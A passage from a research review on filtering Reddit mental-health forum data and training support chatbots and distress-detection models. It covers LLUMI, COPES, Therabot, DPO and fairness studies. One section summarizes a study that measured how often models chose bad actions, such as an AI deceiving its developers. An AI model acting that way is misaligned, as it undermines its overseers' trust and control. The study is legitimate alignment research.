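Length filters affect replies more than posts. In *Exploring negative experiences in psychotherapy using an NLP approach*, which covered 100 subreddits, the median post had 243 words and the median comment had 47. A quarter of the comments had 21 words or fewer. A 50-word minimum would therefore discard more than half of the comments, including most of the brief ones that only tell the poster they are not alone. It would also affect some communities more than others. *Using Large Language Models to Understand Suicidality* reports that, among the mental-health subreddits it examined, posts were shortest in r/schizophrenia and r/EDAnonymous, a forum on eating disorders, and longest in r/PTSD and r/Depression, with average lengths differing by more than 30%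 between the two groups.

Deleted posts are harder to study. *Exploring Language Used in Posts on r/birthcontrol* gives one of the few counts: of 73,426 posts, users had deleted 2,746 and another 267 had been taken down, about 4% together. Users may well delete a larger share of posts about suicide or abuse. Morini and colleagues excluded everything from deleted accounts, which probably removed many throwaway accounts and, with them, some of the most private posts.

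Some researchers also remove users who post in more than one of the groups being compared. Hasan and Saquer deleted the posts of anyone who had written in both mental-health subreddits and the unrelated subreddits they used for comparison. For their bipolar dataset, they removed users who posted in both bipolar and non-bipolar subreddits, which included r/depression. But depressive episodes are a central part of bipolar disorder, so many people with the condition have good reason to post in r/depression too. This filtering makes the classes more distinct than they are in real life, which probably helps explain the very high scores that models achieve on these datasets.

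Hasan and Saquer also reduced a pool of 3.3 million posts to 105,000, with equal numbers for six conditions and a control group. Equal classes give a model enough examples of schizophrenia to learn from, but its predictions will also reflect equal rates of schizophrenia and depression unless someone corrects for this later.

Vote filters drop replies that readers disliked, along with replies that few people saw. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes COPES, a dataset of peer-support replies built with a vote filter and several others. It includes only posts with a mental-health keyword and at least three comments, and only comments with a score of 1 or more.

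### Self-disclosure labels as a filter

A rule that accepts only statements like "I was diagnosed with" can greatly shrink a dataset. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the count at nearly every step in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*. To compare people's language before and after they disclose a diagnosis, they began with everyone whose Reddit posts from 2024 matched a broad search.

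| Requirement | Authors left |
|---|---|
| A post matching the broad search | 83,140 |
| At least 20 posts, one of them with both a diagnosis phrase and a condition | 10,088 |
| A clear first-person statement of a diagnosis | 3,784 |
| One of eight common conditions, and at least five earlier posts | 1,881 |
| No second condition from the list, and no doubt expressed | 865 |
| A usable disclosure post | 739 |

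Fewer than 1% of the authors remained. Much of this loss was intentional, since the search also picked up other illnesses and people writing about somebody else. But the rules also excluded people who only suspected they had a condition, as MindSET's rules do.

The requirement to name only one condition removed 977 of the remaining 1,881 people, more than half. Anxiety and depression often occur together, so it is not unusual for a person to mention both. Ma and colleagues accepted this loss because they wanted clean comparisons between conditions. It would be a serious problem for a detection model, which would be trained on people who named one condition and then used on many patients with two or three. The disclosed diagnoses may also not match clinical ones.

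### Blocklists and quality filters on web text

Developers filter the web collections used for pretraining more crudely, because these are too large for anyone to read. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection whose makers had deleted every page containing any word on a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. This blocklist removed about 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English, according to an automatic dialect tool. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations such as "gay" or "lesbian" were also among the most likely to be removed.

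Later work found similar problems in quality filters, which score a page by how much it resembles text that the developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter used for GPT-3 and ran it on American school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to papers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) compared a range of filters and found that some quality filters in effect select by topic, and that language detectors can fail to recognize English from certain parts of the world.

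None of these studies measured mental-health forums, but there is reason to expect losses there. Hasan and Saquer found more swearing in suicidal posts than in the non-suicidal posts they collected, so a blocklist like C4's would probably remove suicidal posts more often. C4's blocklist removes whole pages, so one reply containing a blocked word could remove an entire thread. Companies may filter quite differently now, though outsiders cannot check.

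### How LLUMI learned from upvotes

LLUMI uses a forum's votes as a training signal. Kim and colleagues wanted a small model that a support community could run on its own computers to help members write better replies. They collected more than 310,000 post-comment pairs from r/SuicideWatch, then removed comments by the original poster and comments under 20 characters.

The fine-tuning set included up to three of the top comments on each post, each with a score of at least 2. This left 42,503 examples, about one in seven of the original pairs. The threshold is low because Reddit normally starts a comment at 1, for its author's own vote, so a score of 2 can mean that one other person upvoted it.

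For preference tuning, the team paired comments scoring in the top 2% with comments from the same thread scoring in the bottom 15%, treating the higher-scoring comment as the better reply and requiring a gap of at least 15 points. A thread whose best reply scored 4 could hardly supply such a pair, so these pairs come from busy threads. The team then added pairs that treated one of the top two human comments as the better reply and the fine-tuned model's own reply as the worse one. The team used the final set of 4,390 pairs for DPO.

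Next, Kim and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Across two rounds, 210 raters gave 1,680 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, to replies from Reddit, GPT-5-nano (a small commercial model) and LLUMI. None of the replies were their own. These are the averages from the first round.

| Quality | Reddit reply | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
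| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

LLUMI beat the forum replies on every measure and came close to GPT-5-nano. The team turned the first-round ratings into 675 more preference pairs, retrained the model and tested it on different posts. The retrained model scored 4.41 for empathy and 4.24 for practical guidance, against 4.34 and 4.32 for GPT-5-nano. Reddit replies scored even lower than before, at 1.80 for practical guidance, which suggests that scores depend considerably on which posts and replies the raters see.

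On a separate test of 100 counselling questions, judged by GPT-4.1, LLUMI scored 4.74 out of 5 for overall quality and GPT-4 scored 4.57. LLUMI did worse on unsolicited medical advice, at 0.10 compared with 0.01 for GPT-4. It may have learned this from Reddit users who advise strangers, but the published comparison has no score for the same model before training, so the tendency could equally have been there already.

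### Whose approval an upvote records

Anyone who reads a thread can vote on its replies. The person who asked for help has at most one vote on each reply, and in a forum for people in crisis they may not come back to use it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may reflect visibility, popularity, writing style or what feels good to bystanders, rather than what helps the person in distress. More people also see and vote on comments that Reddit already ranks highly, which can make those comments even more visible.

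Chandra and colleagues considered using downvoted comments as examples of bad replies but found them unreliable, because low scores often reflected engagement more than relevance.

Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that votes are a poor guide to users' need. They tested 360 correlations between the language of users' posts and the score, share of upvotes or number of comments those posts received. Only nine remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is limited because some of the groups were small and the word lists for signs of difficulty found only 37% of those that human coders found in a validation sample. The study also looked at votes on posts, whereas LLUMI learned from votes on replies.

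The paid raters were outsiders who had not written the posts, and they judged each reply on five qualities that the researchers had chosen. Reddit replies did worst on one of these, practical guidance. But in the opioid forums, members and moderators discourage directive advice, and people who are venting may not want any. If r/SuicideWatch has similar norms, its members could rate the same replies much higher. The raters' scores show that outsiders prefer LLUMI's replies to those on Reddit, but not which replies a suicidal person would find more helpful.

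### Why the tuned model does not sound like the forum

LLUMI was trained on Reddit comments but writes more formally than Reddit users. On an automatic measure of formality, the Reddit replies scored 0.53, GPT-5-nano 0.63 and LLUMI 0.98. LLUMI's final version also wrote longer replies, with 331 words per reply compared with 215 for the Reddit replies, and repeated itself more.

The true gap may be larger, because replies of 215 words are unusually long for Reddit. Morini and colleagues found an average of 52 words in depression forums. In another of Kim's tests, the original Reddit comments averaged 33 words, and their formality was 0.40.

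The paid raters did not cause the rise in formality, which had already reached 0.98 before the model trained on their preferences. The vote filters may have contributed if popular comments are more polished than the rest. But they can hardly explain why the model is so much more formal than the human replies, especially since some of the preference pairs trained it to prefer human comments to its own.

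The starting model is a more likely cause. LLUMI began as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to answer questions like an assistant. Kim and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights, with one pass through the Reddit examples and one through the preference pairs. That may have been enough to change the content of the model's replies but not their assistant-like style. DPO's comparison also rewards only the differences between two replies, so it doesn't encourage casual writing when the better and worse comments are equally casual. Kim and colleagues did add a term that directly raises the probability of the better comment, including its casual style, but with so little training it may not have outweighed what the model had learned before. Settling this would require formality scores for Mistral before any of this training and after fine-tuning alone, which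 the published comparison doesn't include.

A second version of LLUMI, which revises a member's draft, shows a similar pattern. Its training examples were real Reddit comments that GPT-5-nano had rewritten, under instructions to keep a natural Reddit tone and leave out crisis hotlines. Raters preferred this model's revision to the original in 173 of 211 comparisons. But formality rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and raters scored the revisions 2.67 out of 5 for keeping the original writer's style.

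## How a dialogue model takes on the habits of a forum

LLUMI still wrote in the formal style of an assistant after training on Reddit replies. The first version of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, also trained on forum replies, but it gave a despairing reply to a message about depression. This kind of training can produce either result, depending largely on each forum's share of the data, how the developers turn the model's probabilities into text, and what other training the model gets.

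### A weighted mixture of replies

A dialogue model learns from replies that people wrote. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real reply. Suppose 42% of the replies to a certain kind of message tell the writer's own story. If the model gives such replies a probability of 0.9, its average loss on this choice is 1.38. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.42 it reaches its lowest value, 0.680. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequencies in its data, whether or not the frequent replies are good.

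When the data come from several communities, those frequencies are a weighted average:

P(reply | message) = w₁ × P₁(reply | message) + w₂ × P₂(reply | message) + …

P₁ is the probability that someone in the first community would answer the message with that reply. The weight w₁ is the first community's share of the replies to such messages, and the weights add up to 1.

In a hypothetical example, 80% of the training replies come from a forum where half of the replies include a personal story, and 20% come from a forum where a tenth do. The combined rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A model that has learned the data perfectly will tell a personal story in 42% of its replies, although it has no personal experiences. People from the smaller forum would get such stories from the model about four times as often as from one another.

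A forum's weight in the training data depends on its number of replies, not its number of members. In Morini's study, addiction forums received about ten replies per post and depression forums about three. A dataset with equal numbers of posts from each would take roughly 77% of its replies from the addiction forums.

The weights also change with the wording of the message. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of the smaller forum's posts and 1% of the larger forum's, and the larger forum has 80% of all posts, the same as its share of replies. A message with that phrase then has a 71% chance of coming from the smaller forum, and the rate of personal stories in the replies drops from 42% to 21%. So two people who describe the same problem in different words can get different kinds of answer, which is one way a user's identity could affect the support they receive.

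Real models only approximate this mixture because they have limited capacity and developers stop training early. A model trained from a finished assistant also keeps many of the assistant's habits, as if the assistant were another community with a large weight in the mixture.

### When the model always picks the likeliest reply

Training produces probabilities, and developers choose how to turn them into text. If the program draws replies at random according to their probabilities, its output keeps the learned mixture of replies in the same proportions. With greedy decoding, the program instead always takes the most likely option.

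Suppose 55% of the people who answered a certain kind of message gave practical advice and 45% offered only sympathy. The model's replies divide in the same way with random draws, but with greedy decoding the model gives practical advice every time. In the earlier example, greedy decoding would eliminate personal stories, because 58% of the replies don't contain one.

Many systems use something in between, controlled by a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options more strongly. A temperature of 0.5 turns the 55-to-45 split into about 60 to 40, and 0.1 turns it into 88 to 12.

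Models generate replies one word at a time, rather than making the single choice assumed above, so they don't always produce the most common kind of reply. If most sympathetic replies start with "I'm sorry" while advice starts in many different ways, greedy decoding may begin with "I'm sorry" and continue with sympathy, even though advice is more common overall.

### How preference tuning changes the mixture

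Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a model that already produces some mixture of replies. For each message it uses a better reply *b* and a worse reply *w*, and it reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(*b*) / P₀(*b*) ) − log( P(*w*) / P₀(*w*) ) ] )

P(*b*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the better reply, and P₀(*b*) is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the better reply has become since tuning began, and the second measures the same for the worse reply. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to satisfy the preferences. The loss falls when the better reply gains more probability, relative to the frozen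 copy, than the worse one does.

At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 if the model doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one.

A small majority among raters could almost eliminate a kind of reply that raters preferred 40% of the time. Suppose that the model tells personal stories in 42% of its replies, and that raters who compare replies with and without stories prefer the story 60% of the time. If all replies of each kind are treated alike, the average loss is lowest when the σ term equals 0.6. With β at 0.1, reaching that point multiplies the odds of a story by about 58 and raises the share of replies with stories to 98%. With β at 1, the share rises only to 52%. Training may stop well before the loss reaches its minimum.

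### Three versions of Therabot

Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began work on Therabot in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. They needed many conversations about mental health, which forums had. They also had a clinical reason to try forums. Jacobson told the podcast Depresh Mode that cancer survivors with access to such forums had better mental health than those without.

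Jacobson explained in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (What's Your Problem?, 2025) that the team trained the first version on hundreds of thousands of peer-to-peer conversations from the internet. To test it, they wrote that they were feeling depressed and asked what to do. In Jacobson's paraphrase, the model replied that it felt depressed every day, found it hard to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

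This is roughly what the mixture account predicts. People in a depression forum often answer a post by describing their own feelings. That can comfort the person who posted, because it comes from someone who has been through the same thing, but the same words from a chatbot only add to the despair. Alternatively, the model may have been continuing the message as if the same person were still writing, as language models of that period were prone to do, rather than imitating a reply.

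For the second version, the team used transcripts of thousands of training videos for psychotherapists. Asked the same question, this model answered "mm-hm" and then told the user to go on. Within about five turns, it often traced the user's problems to their mother or parents, whom nobody had mentioned. About one in ten of its replies satisfied the team's clinicians. Jacobson says "mm-hm" can be a good response in a room, where the therapist is also nodding, but doesn't work in a chat window. Professionals' habits also transferred badly, so amateurs' text was not the only cause of the poor results.

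The team then wrote its own training data. More than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on the project. They went through treatment manuals tested in randomised trials, picked out the techniques that would work by text, and wrote both the patient's and the therapist's lines. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it entered the training data. About six months before ChatGPT's launch, the team judged roughly nine in ten of the model's replies to be what it wanted. It spent the next two years looking for dangerous replies, such as ones that helped an underweight person lose more weight, and added examples to correct them.

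In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested the third version on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The Mental Elf's independent review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, gives the average changes in PHQ-9 depression scores.

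| Time since start | Therabot group | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| Eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

A fall of 5 points or more counts as clinically meaningful. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reported a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. That figure appears to cover the Therabot group's whole improvement, but people on the waiting list improved about half as much. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the trial, objected in The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* that ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might have had a similar effect. The trial did not compare Therabot with either.

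Expert data did not prevent every unwanted reply. According to Heinz and colleagues, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Jacobson said several users had described symptoms of sexually transmitted diseases and Therabot had advised them on treatment. The advice was fairly reasonable, but the team had not expected these questions and had wanted the chatbot to send people to a doctor. The Star reported that a person reviewed each message before Therabot sent it, whereas The Mental Elf reported that messages were checked afterward. Jacobson's account supports the second version, since he recalled reading most messages within about an hour.

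The evidence for the early failures comes only from the developers' accounts, not from a published comparison of the three versions. Jacobson blames the data rather than the models. He may well be right, but the team built the versions one after another while language models were improving quickly, so a better underlying model could explain part of the progress. The trial tested only the third version, so it can't show how much worse a forum-trained chatbot would have done.

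It is also unclear how much web text Therabot learned from before it was trained on the expert dialogues. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. But the trial paper, as quoted by The Mental Elf, describes a model "fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues", which suggests it had learned from other text first. In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved research studies. Several more trials were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

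### What forum advice did to three small models

COPES, the dataset of peer-support replies that Chandra and colleagues published in September 2026, allows a before-and-after comparison. Its posts come from 55 subreddits and date from 2011 to 2021. Filtering by votes and keywords left 5,536 posts. The team then used GPT-4.1 to identify posts that sought peer support, instructing it to exclude those from people who were venting without inviting a response. After this step and the removal of incomplete entries, 4,455 posts remained, of which the team used 3,118 for training and 668 for testing.

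The models learned from replies that GPT-4.1 wrote. For each Reddit post, it combined the advice in the comments into one reply, usually of 200 to 300 words. It was told to prefer actionable ideas, invent nothing, sound casual and never reveal that it was summarising a thread. It could also write "I've found that" before something a commenter had learned. For DPO, GPT-4.1 also wrote a deliberately unhelpful reply to each post, using one of 11 kinds of bad support, such as dismissing the person's feelings or blaming them.

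Chandra and colleagues trained two general-purpose models, Qwen 3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, and one medical model, MediPhi. Their main measure, strategy alignment, works in three steps:

1. Another model splits each reply into separate pieces of advice, such as "keep a journal".
2. A program finds up to ten similar posts from the same group of subreddits and collects the advice in their reference replies.
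3. A piece of advice counts as aligned if it is close enough in meaning to something in that collection.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi (medical) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The general models improved by more than half, but the medical model's change was not statistically significant. Its starting score was already close to the others' final scores. Even after training, only about half of the models' advice matched anything in the references, and scores varied widely between replies.

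DPO added almost nothing to these scores, perhaps because the unhelpful replies were so plainly bad that the fine-tuned models would rarely have written them anyway. One of the 11 kinds of unhelpful reply turned the conversation to the responder's own experiences. Training against this kind may also have discouraged the personal stories that many forum members value, because it is a hostile version of them.

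The gains also differed greatly between communities. This table gives the percentage change in strategy alignment from each model's starting score, first after fine-tuning and then after fine-tuning and DPO.

| Communities about | Gemma | Qwen | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma and abuse | 90 / 103 | 16 / 20 | 28 / 20 |
| Psychosis and anxiety | 69 / 77 | 57 / 64 | 19 / 20 |
| Compulsive disorders | 20 / 11 | 340 / 398 | 0 / −17 |
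| Coping and therapy | 54 / 43 | 85 / 99 | 10 / 10 |
| Mood disorders | 47 / 44 | 52 / 51 | −5 / −8 |

Large percentages in this table can come from low starting scores. A rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is a gain of 100%, while the same rise from 0.46 is a gain of 22%. Qwen's 398% gain for compulsive disorders requires a starting score of about 0.20 or less, because the measure can't exceed 1. If the final score was near Qwen's overall average of 0.48, the starting score was about 0.10. Only four of the 55 subreddits are in this category, so the figure may also depend on a small number of test posts. Chandra and colleagues treat the 398% gain as an outlier.

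Even without that figure, the gain for a given community depended heavily on the model. Trauma posts had the largest gain in Gemma and the smallest in Qwen, although both models were trained on the same examples. The models' existing habits evidently affected the outcome along with the forum data.

### The change in the kind of advice

Chandra and colleagues divide advice into four types. Problem-focused advice is meant to change the situation, for example by asking for a deadline extension. Emotion-focused advice is meant to soothe. Meaning-focused advice offers a new way to see the situation, and social advice suggests turning to other people.

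Before training, the two general models mostly recommended self-soothing and reframing, whatever the problem. After training, their advice varied more with the community and moved overall from emotion-focused towards problem-focused suggestions. Trauma posts were a partial exception. All three models ended up giving emotion-focused advice most often there, though Gemma gave less of it than before and MediPhi gave more.

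The move towards practical advice might reflect what Reddit users recommend, or it might come from GPT-4.1, which was instructed to prefer actionable ideas when it summarized the comments into reference replies. A summary written that way would keep little of a comment that only says "I've been there, and I'm sorry." Separating the two explanations would require counting the types of advice in the original comments and comparing them with the summaries. Greedy decoding, which the team used for every test reply, could also have exaggerated the change, because a small shift in probability can turn a model's second choice into its first.

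Training also affected how closely replies kept to the subject, which the team measured as the overlap in topics between each model's reply and the reference reply. Results were mixed after fine-tuning. Gemma gained 9.6% for psychosis and anxiety, while Qwen lost 13.3%. After DPO, all three models did worse than before any training, and Gemma's overlap for trauma posts fell by 32.5%. The replies had drifted towards general support and away from the details of the person's problem.

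This may be because both replies in a pair concern the same post and differ mainly in whether they are kind and useful. DPO rewards only such differences, so it does little to keep the model's replies on topic. A user who describes a particular compulsion could then receive a warm reply that would fit almost anyone.

The models' emotional tone changed less than their advice. Only Gemma moved significantly closer to the references on an automatic word-count measure of emotion and tone. Chandra and colleagues warn that a better score on COPES is not evidence that a model is safe or helps people. They also note that the dataset covers only threads that received several replies, although they built it partly to help people whose posts go unanswered.

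### Further pretraining on Reddit communities

COPES and Therabot used forum text to teach models how to reply. Forum text can also affect a model when it is just part of the training text, without any examples of suitable replies. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park et al., 2023) tested this with political communities. The models are very old by current standards, but the design isolates the effect of the text unusually well.

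The researchers took RoBERTa, a model used mainly for classifying text, and GPT-2, an early text generator, and continued their pretraining on six collections of text. Three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political subreddits, and three from left, right and centre news outlets. Before training, the researchers removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. They then measured each model's political leaning with a questionnaire of 62 statements, scored from −10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale.

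Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning subreddits. Most shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news, and longer training on more data did not push it to the extremes.

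Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each, so the models differed only in the text they had been trained on earlier. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, but their scores varied with the group the hate speech targeted.

| Target of the hate speech | After left-leaning subreddits | After right-leaning subreddits |
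|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.84 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 89.96 | 88.43 |
| White people | 85.13 | 86.86 |
| Men | 86.20 | 83.69 |

The first three rows fit the pattern that Feng and colleagues describe, in which left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups. The last row doesn't fit, because the model trained on right-leaning subreddits did worse for men. The gaps are evidence that a community's text can change which groups a model's errors affect, but at one to three points they are weak evidence about the direction for any one group.

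More recently, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) found that newer language models reasoned less well after continued pretraining on posts from X that the researchers classed as junk, partly because the models began to skip steps. Popular posts and short posts did different kinds of damage. Instruction fine-tuning restored some but not all of the lost ability. The experiment concerned the quality of text rather than the norms of a community.

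### Does later training override the forum voice?

Most people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot use a general-purpose assistant. After pretraining, its developers trained it on vast numbers of example conversations and preference pairs, so it is reasonable to suspect that no trace of a depression forum remains.

Several results support this view, at least for style. Today's assistants do not normally answer a depressed person as the first Therabot did. LLUMI stayed formal even after direct training on Reddit comments. Before COPES, Qwen and Gemma recommended much the same self-soothing and reframing to every community, which looks more like an assistant's habit than a forum's. Most shifts in Feng's study were modest, which also suggests that a limited amount of community text does not easily displace what a model has already learned.

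Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the opposite view in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI systems. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving well for one version and badly for the other. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations where, for example, an AI could deceive its developers.

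Before further training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time, and the one trained on text about badly behaved AI did so 51% of the time. All four models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterward, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples remained at 9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 36 to 25 percentage points.

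In one result, however, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model after the later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If the same applied to forums, removing every harmful post from pretraining could leave a model harder to correct.

They also found that later training made the model with good examples slightly worse in some settings. They attribute this to the content of the safety examples, which mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or the pursuit of power. Later training may therefore override only the habits that its examples address. Developers of a general assistant have an obvious reason to include examples of suicidal users but less reason to include examples of users who are venting and don't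 want advice, so an early habit of offering solutions might survive with those users.

Fine-tuning on forum replies raises the opposite problem, because it comes after assistant training and could undo some of it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested something close to this in ten models already trained as assistants. They had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves. Three were negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites. They then trained each model on about 343 reactions based on a single belief.

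The team tested the models on a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six replies, one for each belief. The main analysis covered kinds of questions that the training had left out, such as how the person would cope or why something had happened. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the belief they had been trained on 31% to 41% of the time. The effect was weaker when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant or when there was no such prompt, but 44% to 88% of it remained.

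The training also changed behaviour that the examples didn't cover. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" ones to respond "I don't know" to factual questions that both could answer. Depression forums contain many first-person replies from people who feel worthless or incapable, so a chatbot fine-tuned on them might reproduce some of that outlook even if its developers removed every openly hopeless sentence.

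A real forum would probably have a weaker effect than these examples. Wu and colleagues used synthetic text with one belief at a time, while forum members hold many beliefs and often challenge one another's. Replacing some of the reactions with ones based on another belief made the effect less specific to the original belief than replacing them with neutral replies did. In one model, the shift was also larger when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies (22.0 points) than when they appeared as another person's thoughts (16.5 points). This suggests that training a chatbot to write forum replies carries more risk than including the same threads in its pretraining data.

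None of these experiments on later training used text from mental-health forums. A direct test would pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data include these forums, give both the same assistant training, and compare their replies to people in distress. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which is beyond most university budgets. But they got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining, so researchers could try the forum experiment on an existing model for much less money.

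## Why detection models miss distress more often in some groups

A detection model may miss distress more often in one group because its training data contain too few people from that group. It may also miss distress because people in the group show it differently, or show less of it in writing. More data should help if examples are scarce, but may help little if people's posts hardly reflect how they feel. Most of the relevant studies used Twitter, Facebook or interviews, so their figures may not apply to models trained on mental-health forums.

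### What equalised odds measures

Suppose a model screens a group of younger people and a group of older people, and 100 people in each group have depression. The model detects depression in 80 of those younger people and 60 of those older people. It misses 20 younger people and 40 older people, so it is twice as likely to miss depression in an older person who has it.

The model fails equalised odds because its detection rates differ by 20 percentage points between groups, even if it wrongly flags the same share of people without depression in each group, say 90 out of 900.

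A model can have equal error rates across groups and still perform poorly. A developer could equalise detection rates by making the model worse at detecting distress in younger people, and a model that flagged everyone would have the same error rates in both groups.

Many studies report F1 scores or accuracy for each group, but these depend on how common depression is in the group as well as on the model's error rates. A model that detects 80% of depressed people and wrongly flags 10% of the others has an F1 score of 0.59 in a group where 10% are depressed and 0.84 in a group where 50% are. A gap in F1 between groups therefore doesn't always mean that the model's error rates differ.

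### Two Twitter datasets

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) measured these gaps in two Twitter datasets before large language models became common in this field. CLPsych had 475 users who said they had a depression diagnosis and 475 controls. Multitask, which includes some of the same people, had 1,400 of each. The controls resembled the depressed users in age and gender but were not matched to them by race.

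Neither dataset recorded race, so the team used software that predicts race and gender from the words in a person's tweets. The software was right about 82% of the time for race and 83% for gender, and the team kept only users whose predictions had a confidence above 95%.

The team estimated the make-up of a representative dataset by combining the demographics of Twitter's American users with two national surveys of depression. Both surveys found depression almost twice as common in women as in men. One found no difference by race, and the other found depression 1.25 times as common in White people as in other groups. Even allowing for these differences, both datasets had too many women and too many White people. Hispanic and Latino people were the most underrepresented, and the part of CLPsych used for training had no Hispanic or Latino men at all. Each minority had so few people that the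 team combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group, people of color, and this can hide differences between them.

The models were logistic regressions, which give each word or other feature a weight and add up the weights to reach a decision. The team trained each model 100 times on different random samples of users and averaged the F1 scores.

| Group | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
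| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of color | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of color | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Error rates differed too. On the team's measure of equalised odds, where 0 means no difference between groups, CLPsych scored 0.21 and Multitask 0.13.

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the models do worse for people of color. A group of color did have the lowest score in each dataset, but women of color scored lowest in CLPsych and highest in Multitask. If women of color expressed depression in a way that such models cannot detect, their scores should have been low in both. The reversal suggests that the results depend heavily on which few people of color happened to be in each dataset.

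The size of the gaps also depended on how the team guessed race. The gaps were largest with the high-confidence guesses used in the main results. Scores were still generally lower for people of color when the team guessed race from users' names, or when it used half of each person's tweets to guess race and the other half to detect depression.

### What balancing the data achieved

Aguirre and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of people from each group, using samples of increasing size. Error rates remained higher for people of color than for White users, so small numbers are not the only cause of the gap. But scores for the smaller groups continued to improve even when the team had no more people from those groups and could add only people from other groups, so some signs of depression must be common to several groups.

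The team then changed the mix of people in Multitask. One version followed the survey that found more depression among White people, and another had equal numbers from each group. (A version based on the other survey gave almost the same results as the first.)

| Group | Original mix | Matched to survey | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
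| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

With equal numbers, the gap between White men and men of color fell from 0.38 to 0.20, mostly because the score for White men fell by 0.15. The score for men of color rose by only 0.03. Balancing probably meant discarding many White users, which would leave the model with less training data.

The survey-matched version helped men of color more. Their score rose by 0.11, which accounts for just over half of the narrowing of the gap in that version. But it did not improve equalised odds, which went from 0.13 to 0.14. Aguirre and colleagues describe the equal-numbers version as a considerable improvement on both of their fairness measures, but the change in equalised odds, from 0.13 to 0.12, is within the margin of error. Their other measure improved more clearly, from 0.18 to 0.12.

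### Boy bands as a sign of depression

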